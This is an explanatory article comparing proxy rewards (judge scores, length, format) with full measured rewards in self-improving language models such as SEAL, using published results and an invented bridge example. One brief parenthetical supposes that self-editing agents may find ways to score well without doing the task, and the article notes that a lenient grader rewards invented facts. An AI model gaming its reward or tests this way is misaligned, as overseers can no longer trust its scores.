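# Proxy Reward and Full Reward in Self-Improving Language Models

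## Self-edits and the two ways of scoring them

A self-improving language model helps with its own further training. It writes the data or picks the settings for its next update, or rewrites some of its own code, and an automatic procedure decides which changes to keep. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a model raises its own capabilities over repeated rounds without continuous human supervision. The definition allows help from other programs, such as a second model that grades outputs, as long as the loop runs by itself once started.

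The procedure scores each proposed change to decide whether to keep it. The full reward is the score from making the change and testing the changed model, which is slow. The proxy reward is a score that another language model assigns after reading the proposal, which is quick.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts, which makes the model more likely to produce similar text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies the target texts. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let fine-tuning use fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training only a pair of thin matrices added beside each large one. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of target texts. The model produces an output,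 which receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable.

A self-edit is a change that a model proposes to make to itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) uses the term for training data that the model writes, sometimes with settings such as the learning rate. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong et al., 2026) extends it to any executable procedure for updating the system, which could in principle be arbitrary code. Some recent systems skip training data and change the weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters weakens one direction in two of its matrices by 5% and then does significantly better on problems it had not seen. In the same paper, a 9-billion-parameter model edits its own weights and its score falls from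 47.5% to zero.

### The SEAL loop

SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), by Zweiger and colleagues, is the standard example of a model that learns to write better self-edits. Its main task is to get the facts of a short passage into the weights, so that the model can answer questions about the passage without having it in the prompt. The passages come from SQuAD, a public dataset of passages with questions and reference answers.

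1. The model, with weights θ, receives a context C, here the passage. A test τ goes with it, here about five questions with their answers, which the model does not see at this stage.
2. The model writes a self-edit SE. The prompt asks for a list of implications of the passage.
3. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit, which gives new weights θ′ = SFT(θ, SE). Each line of the list serves as one training document, the passage itself goes in as well, and the training uses LoRA.
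4. The changed model answers the questions in τ without the passage.
5. A grader compares the answers with the reference answers, and the result becomes the reward r.
6. The reward trains the original model to write self-edits more like the ones that scored well.

Steps 3 to 5 are the inner loop, which applies one self-edit and tests the changed model. The outer loop repeats the whole procedure and produces a better proposer.

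Zweiger and colleagues ran this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without training on the passages, and training on the bare passage raised this only to 33.5%. Adding implications that the model wrote before any reinforcement learning raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the model's implications gave 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% from implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. The passage was the same in every case and only the added text differed, so a score can distinguish more useful text from less useful text.

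They also tried SEAL on puzzles from ARC, a benchmark of abstract reasoning on coloured grids. For these puzzles, a self-edit contains only a choice of data transformations (such as rotations and flips), a learning rate, a number of passes over the data and the part of the text that counts towards the loss. The share of self-edits that led to a correct solution rose from 20% to 72.5%. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because they knew a good configuration could solve them.

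An invented passage will serve as a running example. It reports that Marta Lind designed the Halden Bridge, that the bridge opened in 1894, that a flood carried off the middle span in 1902, and that the town rebuilt the span in steel. The test has five questions, and the model gets one right by guessing. It then proposes two lists of implications:

- List A is fluent and a little essayistic. The rebuilding shows how much the town depended on the crossing; the change of material suggests that its engineers had learned from the failure; the history of the bridge illustrates how floods shape public works.
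- List B is dull. Marta Lind designed the Halden Bridge. The designer of the Halden Bridge was Marta Lind. The Halden Bridge opened in 1894. A flood in 1902 destroyed its middle span. The new span was steel.

Suppose that a copy trained on list A answers two questions out of five, and a copy trained on list B answers four.

### Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning

SEAL's basic reward is binary:

r(SE, τ, θ) = 1 if training on SE improves the model's performance on τ, and 0 otherwise.

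Both lists earn a 1 under this rule, since each lets the model answer more than the one question it could answer before. Zweiger and colleagues used a stricter rule for the passage task. The model wrote five self-edits per passage. For each self-edit, they trained and tested the model three times with different random seeds, and they kept only the self-edit with the best average score. This is best-of-n selection with n = 5, and in this example it would keep only list B.

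SEAL uses ReST-EM to train the model on the self-edits that earn a reward, so that it proposes better ones. Zweiger and colleagues chose this method after finding the more usual reinforcement-learning algorithms unstable in this setting. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST-EM for mathematics and programming problems. The method samples many outputs from the current model, discards those with reward 0, fine-tunes on the rest, and repeats. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates two steps. The expectation step reweights the model's outputs by their reward, so a binary reward leaves only the successes, and the maximisation step fits the model to the reweighted set.

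It may not be obvious that fine-tuning on survivors counts as reinforcement learning. The link is in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. For N contexts with M self-edits each, the estimated direction that raises expected reward is

(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ log p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ),

where p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ) is the probability that the model writes self-edit j given context i. A self-edit with r = 0 drops out of the sum. One with r = 1 contributes exactly the term that ordinary fine-tuning on its text would contribute. The scores therefore affect the model only through the filter: two scoring methods that let the same self-edits through will train the same proposer, however different their numbers look.

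SEAL differs in one respect from the problems for which Singh and colleagues designed the method. Their reward, r(x, y), depends only on the problem and the answer, so a correct solution to an equation stays correct when the model changes. SEAL's reward also depends on the model's weights, θ. The same list may help a model that can't answer questions about the Halden Bridge but not a later version that can already name its designer, and a list that one version learns from easily may disturb another. Scores collected with old weights therefore become outdated, so SEAL samples new self-edits and tests them on the current model in each round.

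The reward's dependence on θ also complicates the gradient, because nobody can differentiate through copying, training and testing the model. Zweiger and colleagues therefore treat the reward as a constant when they compute the update, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

### Full reward and proxy reward

The full reward R of a self-edit is the score it earns when the system applies it and tests the changed model on the target task. In the example R is 0.4 for list A and 0.8 for list B. One can also state it as a gain over the unchanged model, which makes no difference to the ranking as long as the passage and the model are the same. Across passages it does make a difference, and Cheong and colleagues therefore record a normalised gain,

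(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before),

that is, the share of the possible improvement that the self-edit achieved. With one question in five right at the start, list A has a normalised gain of 0.25 and list B of 0.75.

Even R is only an estimate of a self-edit's true value, which is the improvement we would see if we could measure what we care about without error. Five questions about a bridge give a noisy sample of that improvement.

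The proxy reward P is a score that stands in for R and is quicker to compute because it doesn't involve θ′. Suppose that a judge, a language model prompted to score text, reads the passage and both lists. It scores the lists using a rubric, a written list of criteria, which covers accuracy, insight and variety. The judge gives list A 8 out of 10 and list B 5, so choosing by P keeps list A, even though choosing by R would keep list B. P is attractive because it takes only one reading, while a single evaluation in SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds of training and testing.

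A rubric that rewarded stating every fact in the passage, one per sentence, would probably have reversed the result in favor of list B. This might be the better rubric, since Zweiger and colleagues report that their trained model seemed to settle on self-edits that break a passage into simple facts, but they learned that by running the full reward.

This kind of judge is different from the grader inside SEAL's own loop. The grader is also a language model, GPT-4.1, but it checks the changed model's answers against reference answers after training, and it is part of R. The choice of grader can also affect the scores. Cheong and colleagues used a different model and a shorter prompt, and they list this among the possible reasons why their accuracies differ from SEAL's.

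### What a proxy can look at

Proxies differ mostly in how much of the process from text to changed model they take into account.

The proxy rewards that take the least compute measure only surface features of the text. Builders of large training sets have long filtered web pages this way, using rules such as a minimum number of sentences or a list of banned words. For self-edits, the obvious feature to measure is length. Cheong and colleagues counted the characters in each self-edit as a rough measure of how much information it carried, and in the two settings where accuracy declined over repeated rounds, the self-edits also got shorter. In SEAL, asking the untrained model for a "long" list of implications raised accuracy from 39.7% to 49.3%, which was higher than the accuracy after two rounds of reinforcement learning with the ordinary prompt. Asking for a "very long" list gave 45.0%. So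 length carries some information here, but a rule that always preferred longer text would have favored the "very long" lists over the more accurate "long" ones.

A judge can go further because it can assess meaning. The same approach is widely used to select ordinary training data. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text filtered for educational value using a classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings of pages. Models trained on the filtered text scored 12% higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than models trained on unfiltered text. This is decent evidence that a judge's ratings can help predict training value, at least on average over a very large number of pages. Picking the best of five lists about the same bridge requires finer distinctions, and the FineWeb-Edu result does not show whether a judge can make them.

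A reader who sees only the training text also misses the training settings, such as the learning rate. In one run by Cheong and colleagues, the model proposed its own learning rate along with its instructions for writing data, and accuracy on the validation passages was 4.4%. They attribute this result to a learning rate that was too high.

Other proxies use the model's own answers in place of reference answers. The system samples many answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct, or it rewards answers the model is more confident in. These methods suit questions with short answers better than lists of implications, but they could be adapted. The system could ask the model several times, with the passage in view, who designed the bridge, and then penalize any list that contradicts the majority answer. Zweiger and colleagues object that these rewards are limited by what the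 model can already evaluate. The objection seems right, though incomplete, and it applies to any judge that is the same model as the proposer.

A fourth approach tries to estimate the effect on training without doing the training. Yang and colleagues describe Craw4LLM, a web crawler that ranks pages by their predicted influence on pretraining (the first, large-scale stage of training) and visits the highest-ranked first. It reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while crawling 21% of the pages. Of the proxies that never train a model on the candidate, this one comes closest to the quantity that R measures. It is still a prediction, and its accuracy for a particular model after several rounds of self-editing depends on how much that model has come to differ from the ones used to build the predictor.

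The last method is a small or partial test. It applies the self-edit, so it is not strictly a proxy, but people also use it to save compute on a proper evaluation. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, had a model with 0.8 billion parameters edit its own weights. They kept an edit if it gained at least one correct answer over two batches of 32 practice questions and did no worse on either batch. In more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit, accuracy on separate validation questions fell. Using batches of 128 questions and requiring a gain of three answers helped, but on the harder of their two mathematics datasets, a third of such rounds still made the model worse. The search as a whole could still succeed. Their best run that started from the unedited model went from 11.8% to 61.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A fallible score can still be useful when a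 few edits improve the model greatly and the test identifies them. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a similar loop in which an edit must pass a paired test that the editing model never sees. The loop then reports accuracy on a further set of problems that were not used to select edits.

The score from a judge with a fixed prompt does not depend on θ, unlike the score from a test of any size. The judge gives list B 5 out of 10 in both the first round and the tenth, though R may have fallen to zero in between because the model has learned the facts. Agreement between P and R at the start of training therefore does not guarantee agreement later, even if the judge never changes.

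P can lead to the right choice without equaling R. A judge that gave list A a 2 and list B a 3 would be badly calibrated but would still choose correctly. The test of P is how the full reward of the self-edit it selects compares with that of the best one available. In the example, these rewards are 0.4 and 0.8, so choosing by P loses 0.4, or two questions in five, on a single passage. An outer loop makes such choices for every passage in every round and trains the next proposer on the results, so the central question for the subject is when choosing by P gives nearly the same model as choosing by R.

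## What full evaluation measures, costs and misses

Judging a proxy by how well its choices match the full reward's assumes that the full reward's choices are good. SEAL is a good system for examining both this assumption and how long the full reward takes to compute, because Zweiger and colleagues published SEAL's running times and the details of its test.

### The cost of a round

With 5 self-edits for each of 50 passages and 3 training runs per self-edit, a round of SEAL's outer loop requires

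50 × 5 × 3 = 750 inner loops.

This takes about 6 hours on two H100s, Nvidia processors for large-scale AI work. Each inner loop averages 29 seconds, just under the 30 to 45 seconds that Zweiger and colleagues give for one evaluation. Evaluating a self-edit with all three seeds takes almost a minute and a half. The total works out to about seven minutes on both processors for each of the 50 winning self-edits in the proposer's training set.

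Two rounds take 12 hours, which is modest by the standards of commercial AI. But Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and the passages are short. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large would need about 60 hours per round on the same hardware. Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's two lead authors, said in VentureBeat's *Self improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* that larger models are better at generating useful self-edits. If so, the method works best on the models that take longest to train.

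Limits on computing time can also change which self-edits count as successes. For the ARC puzzles, SEAL tested 15 self-edits on each of 11 training puzzles, which took two to three hours with a model of only 1 billion parameters. To save time, Zweiger and colleagues threw out any self-edit that needed more than 375 training steps, so one that solved its puzzle in 400 steps received no reward.

A judge avoids most of this computation. It reads the passage and the self-edit once, whereas an inner loop for the passage task trains on the same text ten times. Each training pass also takes two to three times as much computation as a reading, because it must work backwards through the network to calculate how to change the weights. If the judge is the same size as the model, one inner loop takes as much computation as 20 to 30 readings, and three seeds take as much as 60 to 90, not counting the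 computation the changed model needs to answer questions. If a judge call took one second, scoring all 250 self-edits would take about four minutes. A larger judge, or one that writes out its reasoning before giving a score, would narrow the gap.

A string match, which checks whether an answer contains the expected text, takes almost no compute. Zweiger and colleagues mention it as the kind of check that keeps reinforcement learning's compute needs low for problems with verifiable solutions. But it can't choose between the two lists about the Halden Bridge, since there is no reference list to match. It could only check the changed model's answers, after the system has already done the compute-heavy training.

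The full reward also requires more calls to a language model than a judge that scores the self-edits directly. With about five questions per passage, 750 inner loops produce about 3,750 answers for GPT-4.1 to grade, while the judge would need 250 calls. Cheong and colleagues tested 750 self-edits per round and ran each passage's questions three times, so they had about 11,000 answers to grade. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of GPT-4.1 because of the cost.

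Improving the prompt also raises accuracy and takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Asking the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, instead of listing implications, gave 49.4% without any reinforcement learning, and two rounds of training raised this to 55.6%. Across the five prompts that Zweiger and colleagues tried, two rounds added between 2.5 and 11.4 points. The outer loop therefore adds accuracy that a better prompt alone does not, but someone with little compute should probably try several prompts first.

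### Noise in a single score

For all its cost, the full reward of one self-edit is a very rough measurement. Suppose that the five questions about a passage are a random sample of the reasonable questions one could ask about it, and that a model trained on some self-edit could answer a share p of all such questions. The standard error of its score on m questions, which is the typical distance between the score and p, is

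√(p(1 − p)/m).

With p = 0.45, which is close to SEAL's average, and m = 5, this is √(0.45 × 0.55/5) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points. Such a self-edit scores 20% or less about one time in four and 80% or more about one time in eight. In the running example, list B's two-question lead is weak evidence by itself that list B is better than list A.

Averaging over seeds removes only part of this error. The seed controls random details of training, such as the order of the documents, so a copy may learn the bridge's opening date in one run and miss it in the next. Three runs average out some of this luck, but all three use the same five questions. If the luck of training is independent from question to question, the variance (the square of the standard error) of an average over k seeds is

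(V_questions + V_seeds/k)/m.

Here V_seeds is the variance that comes from training luck, V_questions is the variance that comes from some questions being harder than others, and the two add up to p(1 − p). If training luck caused all of the variance, using three seeds would reduce the standard error from 22 points to 13. If it caused half, the error would fall to 18, and if it caused none, the error would stay at 22. Asking fifteen questions after a single training run would reduce the error to 13 points, matching the best case for three seeds with about a third of the training compute, but SQuAD supplies only about five questions per passage.

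Comparisons between self-edits for the same passage are more reliable than these figures imply, because all of them are scored on the same questions. A hard question lowers all the scores together and has little effect on which is highest. If two self-edits each have a p of 0.45, and on one question in five one of the trained models is right and the other wrong, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.2/5), or 20 points. With a separate set of five questions for each self-edit, it would be 31 points.

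The confidence intervals that Cheong and colleagues report allow a rough check on real data. For the rewriting prompt, before any reinforcement learning, scores varied across passages with a standard deviation of about 23 points when they tested one self-edit per passage. The standard deviation was about 17 points when they averaged 15 self-edits per passage, on a different set of passages. Averaging removes most of the variation between self-edits, so the 17 points mainly reflect differences between the passages and their questions. Those differences account for more than half of the total variance but don't affect which of a passage's self-edits scores highest. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 15 points per self-edit and reflects both real differences in quality and luck.

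Choosing the best of five such scores favours lucky self-edits as well as good ones. The outer loop can still learn from these choices because each round includes 50 of them, enough for a real advantage, such as stating each fact in its own sentence, to recur across passages while the luck varies.

The error is also much smaller for the averages that papers report. Zweiger and colleagues tested on 200 passages with 974 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. Sampling error could easily explain SEAL's lead of 0.7 points over implications from GPT-4.1, but not its gain of about 7 points from two rounds of training.

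### What the test leaves out

More questions and seeds would bring the score closer to the average result on SEAL's test, but what the test measures would still differ in several ways from what most people would want from a self-improving model.

The first difference is the grading. GPT-4.1's instructions allow extra information in the changed model's answer, provided that the answer fully conveys the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. If the reference answer is "Marta Lind", then "Marta Lind, who also designed the town hall" should pass, even if someone else designed the town hall. A self-edit that teaches the right facts along with some invented ones can therefore earn full marks. (Agents that edit their own code may find further ways to score well without doing the task.)

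SEAL also discards the changed copy after the test. The reward measures how well a model learns one passage in isolation and does not penalize forgetting. A self-edit that taught all five facts about the Halden Bridge but erased everything the model knew about other bridges would still get a perfect score.

Zweiger and colleagues ran a separate experiment to see how much this matters. They gave the model a sequence of eight test passages and applied a self-edit for each, keeping the changes from one passage to the next. After each update, they retested the model on all the passages it had already seen. Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated, but it did not collapse completely. The standard errors of individual results were between 2 and 4 points, so the overall decline is better established than any single step in it. The experiment did not test whether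 the updates damaged knowledge or skills the model had before the first passage.

One remedy that they suggest is to change the reward so that it penalises such losses. A simple version would be

gain on the new passage − λ × loss on earlier passages,

where λ sets how much forgetting matters. This would make a slow reward slower. After 100 passages, each inner loop would have to answer and grade about 500 old questions as well as the five new ones, unless the system tested only a sample of them.

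Pari told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning appears to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. This may help future designs, but SEAL's inner loop is supervised fine-tuning, and repeating that step caused the forgetting in the eight-passage experiment.

The last gap is that SEAL can't compute a reward without questions and reference answers, which most text, unlike SQuAD's passages, doesn't come with. Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from training SEAL on unlabelled text. They suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. That would make many more texts usable and allow more than five questions per passage. However, the model's self-edits would then be tested on questions it had written itself. If it misread the date of the flood as 1894, it could write a question with that date as the answer, and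 the reward would then favour a self-edit that taught the same mistake.

### From one passage to two hundred

If learning one passage at a time were a good stand-in for learning many, the same sources of training text should do well in both settings. The June 2025 version of the SEAL paper reports accuracy for both. In the many-passage setting, the model trains on material from all 200 test passages in a single run, then answers all 974 questions.

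| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL comes first in both settings, and Zweiger and colleagues describe the ranking as similar. But the text from GPT-4.1 is 6.6 points ahead of the untrained model's text in the single-passage setting and 1.6 points behind it when training on all 200 passages. The 1.6 points could be sampling error, but a swing of more than 8 points is harder to explain that way. Someone who used the single-passage reward to choose between these two sources would have picked GPT-4.1 by a wide margin and gained nothing from the choice when training on all 200 passages.

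The table doesn't show why this happened. Zweiger and colleagues attribute SEAL's own lower score with many passages to interference between updates, but the two settings also differ in other ways. With 200 passages, they combined five self-edits per passage, treated each whole list as one training document rather than splitting it into lines, and trained for three passes over the data instead of ten. Any of these changes might suit one style of writing better than another.

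These many-passage figures may not be final. VentureBeat reports that the team later released a much expanded version of the paper, and SLT Creative's summary, *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)*, gives SEAL about 58% with 200 passages instead of 43.8%. Its single-passage figures are the same as in June. The higher number probably comes from the expanded version, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence for that. If the summary is right, SEAL's score rose by about 14 points between versions, more than the gap between the best and worst sources of training text in the June table. The ranking of the sources may also have changed, so the reversal above applies only to the June 2025 experiments.

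### Searching with the full reward

SEAL's prompt fixes the kind of self-edit that the model writes. Cheong and colleagues removed this restriction to see whether a model could find a better kind, using the full reward as a guide. They used Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before it answers. In each round, the model proposed five templates without seeing any passage. Each template had an instruction for turning a passage into training text, plus settings such as the learning rate. The model then followed each template three times for each of 50 passages, and the system trained a copy of the model on each result and tested that copy.

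In one version of the experiment, the model proposed templates from scratch each time. In the other, it could see an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores. For comparison, Cheong and colleagues also trained the model with two of SEAL's fixed prompts, the standard implications prompt and the stronger rewriting prompt. Accuracy on 200 validation passages was as follows.

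| Rounds of training | Implications | Rewriting | Own templates, no archive | Own templates, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The 95% confidence intervals are mostly about ±3 points. With the archive, the model's own templates did much better than the implications prompt and peaked at 45.1%, below the 50.3% that the rewriting prompt achieved before any training.

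The search also narrowed quickly, even though the prompt told the model to be creative and to prefer risky ideas over predictable ones. Cheong and colleagues measured how similar the five templates in a round were to each other, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity of the instructions rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive, and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. With the archive, all five templates also had the same training settings in the last two rounds.

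The training method explains much of this. For each passage, the system kept the two templates with the best scores and trained the proposer to write them again. That gives up to 100 training examples per round, but they contain at most five different templates, because all 50 passages share the same five. A template that scores slightly better on most passages will fill a large part of the training set, and the next five proposals will resemble it. An accurate reward does not prevent this and may speed it up, because the same template will win more consistently.

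The reward also compares only the templates the model proposes. Without the archive, the model settled on templates for generating metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. For the Halden Bridge, such a template might produce a sentence comparing the bridge to a gear in a machine, which would not help anyone remember that the bridge opened in 1894. The full reward correctly gave these templates low scores. But the method kept the best two of the five proposed templates as long as they improved on the unchanged model by any amount, and none of the five was designed to produce a plain list of facts.

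The archive also mixed scores from two set-ups, although full rewards are only comparable within one. Cheong and colleagues started it with four of SEAL's templates and copied their scores from SEAL's published results, including about 49% for each of the top two. SEAL had used a different model and grader, and had added the original passage to the training text, which Cheong and colleagues chose not to do. These changes affected some templates far more than others. The rewriting prompt scored about 50% in both studies, while the implications prompt fell from 39.7% to 20.3%, perhaps because a rewritten passage contains most of the original and a list of implications may not. One of the top two templates was a version of the implications prompt that asked for a long list, so its 49% was probably too high for the new conditions. No new template beat either score, so the top two never changed,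 and the model's proposals converged on a mixture of them.

The decline of the rewriting prompt may be the most important result for anyone planning to rely on the full reward. Two rounds of training raised its accuracy by about 6 points in SEAL, but four rounds lowered it by almost 10 in Cheong and colleagues' experiments, even though every round trained the proposer on self-edits that had scored well. Cheong and colleagues suggest several causes, including the missing original passage, settings tuned for an older model, and repeated fine-tuning of a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, but they did not test these separately. They also suspect that selection favoured short rewrites, which contain fewer errors, and so taught the model to leave facts out. This would be consistent with its self-edits getting shorter.

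The full reward tests how much a self-edit helps a temporary copy of the model. It does not test how training on the winning self-edits affects the proposer, even though that is the change the outer loop keeps. Cheong and colleagues measured the proposer's progress on the validation passages after each round, but they did not use the result to decide whether to keep the new version. A rule that kept the best proposer so far would have left the rewriting prompt at 50.3%, though an unbiased final score would then require a further set of passages.

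Compute also limited the search. Testing one template takes 150 self-edits, three for each of 50 passages. At SEAL's speed, with one training run per self-edit, this takes over an hour on two H100s, so the model could try only five templates in a round.

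## Direct comparisons of cheap judges with measured improvement

The most direct test of a judge would be to run the same outer loop twice, keeping the self-edits with the highest full reward in one run and those the judge scores highest in the other, and then compare the resulting proposers. The June 2025 version of the SEAL paper does not include this experiment, although the expanded version from later that year may. The June version does report accuracy for five different prompts, before and after training. We can use those figures to check some predictors of a self-edit's value that need even less computation than a judge, such as the self-edit's length or how closely it resembles the test.

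### Asking for a longer list

SEAL ordinarily prompts the model to list implications of the passage. Zweiger and colleagues also tried prompts for a long list, a very long list, a few rewritten versions of the passage, and a version in question-and-answer form. They ran two rounds of full-reward training with each prompt.

| Prompt | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | Total gain (points) |
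|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 7.3 |
| Long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 2.5 |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 7.1 |
| Rewriting | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% | 6.2 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% | 11.4 |

All the prompts are tested on the same 974 questions. If two trained models differ on 20% to 40% of them, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.4 to 2 points, so gaps of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance.

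The word "long" adds 9.6 points before any training, enough to put the model's lists ahead of GPT-4.1's ordinary ones.

Length is a poor rule for ranking, though. Always choosing the longest of the three lists would give 45.0%, compared with 44.7% on average for choosing one at random.

Why would a longer list help at all? Part of the answer is probably coverage. Suppose that a passage contains ten facts that a test might ask about, and that each line of a list states one of them at random. A list of n lines then covers an expected share of

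1 − 0.9ⁿ

of the facts. That is 41% for 5 lines, 79% for 15 and 96% for 30. The first ten extra lines add 38 points of coverage and the next fifteen add only 17. A longer list also has room to state a fact in more than one way, as list B does with the designer of the Halden Bridge.

A longer list also means more training. With one update per line and ten passes over the data, lists of 5 and 30 lines, each plus the passage, give 60 and 310 updates respectively, at the same learning rate. Some of the benefit of length could come from these extra updates rather than from the text. The extra updates don't seem essential, though, since the rewriting prompt does as well as the long list and asks for only a few documents, each about as long as the passage.

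Coverage can level off but can't fall, so something else must have caused the drop from 49.3% to 45.0%. The model may run out of things to write. A long list about the Halden Bridge might include the fact that the bridge was eight years old when the flood came, which follows from the passage. A very long list might also include a guess, such as that heavy rain caused the flood, or repeat the opening date six times. Alternatively, 300 or more updates at a learning rate suited to shorter lists may damage the model.

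The trained results favour the explanation based on the text. One round of training raised the very long prompt by 6.5 points, which almost closed the gap with the long prompt. The outer loop changes what the proposer writes but not the inner loop's settings, so better text was enough to remove most of the penalty. But the proposer may also have learned to write shorter lists, which would have reduced the number of updates. The June paper doesn't report list lengths, so this remains possible.

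### What training adds to length

In the one example that Zweiger and colleagues show in full, the self-edit becomes much longer over the rounds of training, though they say the change is sometimes subtler in other examples. The outer loop may therefore be using hours of computation to learn something that adding the word "long" to the prompt could achieve without training.

The table supports this in part. The long prompt gains least from training, as one would expect if length had already supplied much of what training teaches. Its 2.5 points are also within the range of luck. (Zweiger and colleagues write that training added roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, which doesn't match their own figure for this prompt.)

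But length can't explain all of the gains. The very long prompt gains 7.1 points, though still longer lists are unlikely to help there. Rewriting gains 6.2 points from a prompt that never mentions length. Something else about the text must have improved, and the shift towards simple facts is a reasonable candidate.

Training also did not make up for a weak prompt. After two rounds, the ordinary prompt still scored 2.3 points lower than the long prompt had before training. If all five lists for a passage are short, the winning list will be short too.

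The benefit of further training is uncertain. Jyothish Pari told VentureBeat that gains after only a few steps of reinforcement learning gave him hope that more compute would bring further improvement. The table gives mixed support. In the second round, the ordinary prompt gained 3.3 points and the question-and-answer prompt 5.9, but the other three changed by less than a point. Those three already had the highest scores, so they may be close to the limit of this method with this model. Zweiger and colleagues report diminishing returns after the second round with the ordinary prompt.

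None of this shows whether length helps to choose between self-edits written for the same prompt, which is the choice the outer loop makes. The long prompt may do better because it changes the kind of list the model writes, even if the longest of five lists from that prompt is no better than the rest. The longest could even be the worst in many cases, if the model tends to write long, unfocused lists when it misinterprets a passage.

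The connection between length and full reward also seems to vary between set-ups. SEAL's training made at least some self-edits longer, while the rewrites in Cheong and colleagues' experiments got shorter as accuracy fell. A rule against shortening might have helped in those experiments. Length may therefore be more useful as a warning sign than as a score to maximise.

### Matching the format of the test

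The format of a self-edit is another guide that takes no extra compute. SEAL tests the changed model with short questions, so self-edits written as short questions and answers seem like the best preparation. Zweiger and colleagues also cite some earlier evidence for this from *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025), which found that question-and-answer pairs can work better than implications.

In SEAL, the question-and-answer prompt scored 37.3% before training, the lowest of the five prompts. This was less than 4 points above training on the passage alone and 12 points below the rewriting prompt. A judge whose rubric rewarded resemblance to the test would have favoured the question-and-answer prompt.

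The coverage argument may explain this. A question-answer pair such as "Who designed the Halden Bridge? Marta Lind" prepares the model for only one question. The pair doesn't help if the test question is about the flood, whereas a rewritten passage always mentions the designer, the flood and the steel span. To write useful pairs, the model has to predict the test questions, and an untrained model may do this badly.

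Training helped this prompt more than any other, raising its score by 11.4 points. It finished 1.7 points ahead of ordinary implications, though a lead that small could be luck. If the explanation above is right, the proposer learned which questions were worth writing. The format was therefore better than its first score suggested, but it still finished almost 7 points behind rewriting.

Format rules can remove obvious junk. GPT-4.1 often began its output with a line announcing the list, so Zweiger and colleagues deleted the first line whenever the second began with "1." The rule requires no judge or test. They don't report how much it affected GPT-4.1's score, but a line that introduces a list teaches a model little about the topic.

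### Testing a prompt before training the proposer

A developer choosing between prompts can test each one with the untrained model instead of relying on surface features. The outer loop then only has to be run for the prompt that performs best. The test still uses the inner loop, so it isn't a proxy reward, but it replaces a long measurement with a much shorter one.

At SEAL's average of 29 seconds per inner loop, testing one self-edit for each of 200 passages takes about 1.6 hours on two H100s, or 8 hours for five prompts. Training a proposer for two rounds with each of the five prompts takes 60 hours, not counting any final tests.

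The short test works well on SEAL's figures. Across the five prompts, the correlation between accuracy before training and accuracy after two rounds is 0.86. The rewriting prompt ranks first throughout, and the order of all five is the same after one round as before training. After two rounds, the long and very long prompts have swapped places, and so have the ordinary and question-and-answer prompts, but both new leads could be due to chance.

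Scores before training predict the order of the prompts more reliably than the size of the gaps between them. Each point of difference before training corresponds to only about half a point afterwards, because the weaker prompts tend to gain more. Rewriting also leads the long prompt by just 0.1 points before training, so a slightly different set of passages could have put the long prompt first. Choosing the long prompt would have lowered the final score by 3.8 points.

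Five prompts are a very small sample, and the results from Cheong and colleagues show how the short test can fail. Three of their four set-ups kept the same relative order from the start to the fourth round, with rewriting first, then the model's own templates without an archive, then implications. Rewriting's lead over implications shrank from 30 points to 13. But the set-up with the archive began last, at 4.4%, and finished second, at 36.5%.

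The first score reflected the excessive learning rate, which the system could quickly correct. An early test seems much less trustworthy when the system can revise the instructions and settings during training than when they stay fixed.

### Using a known recipe

For SEAL's ARC puzzles, a self-edit is a short list of settings, and a good list already existed before the experiment. Earlier research had used one configuration for every puzzle. Zweiger and colleagues compared a hand-made configuration of this kind with the self-edits that the model chose for itself.

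The hand-made configuration solved all eight test puzzles, while 72.5% of the trained model's self-edits succeeded. A rule that scored each self-edit by its similarity to that configuration might well have outperformed the full reward.

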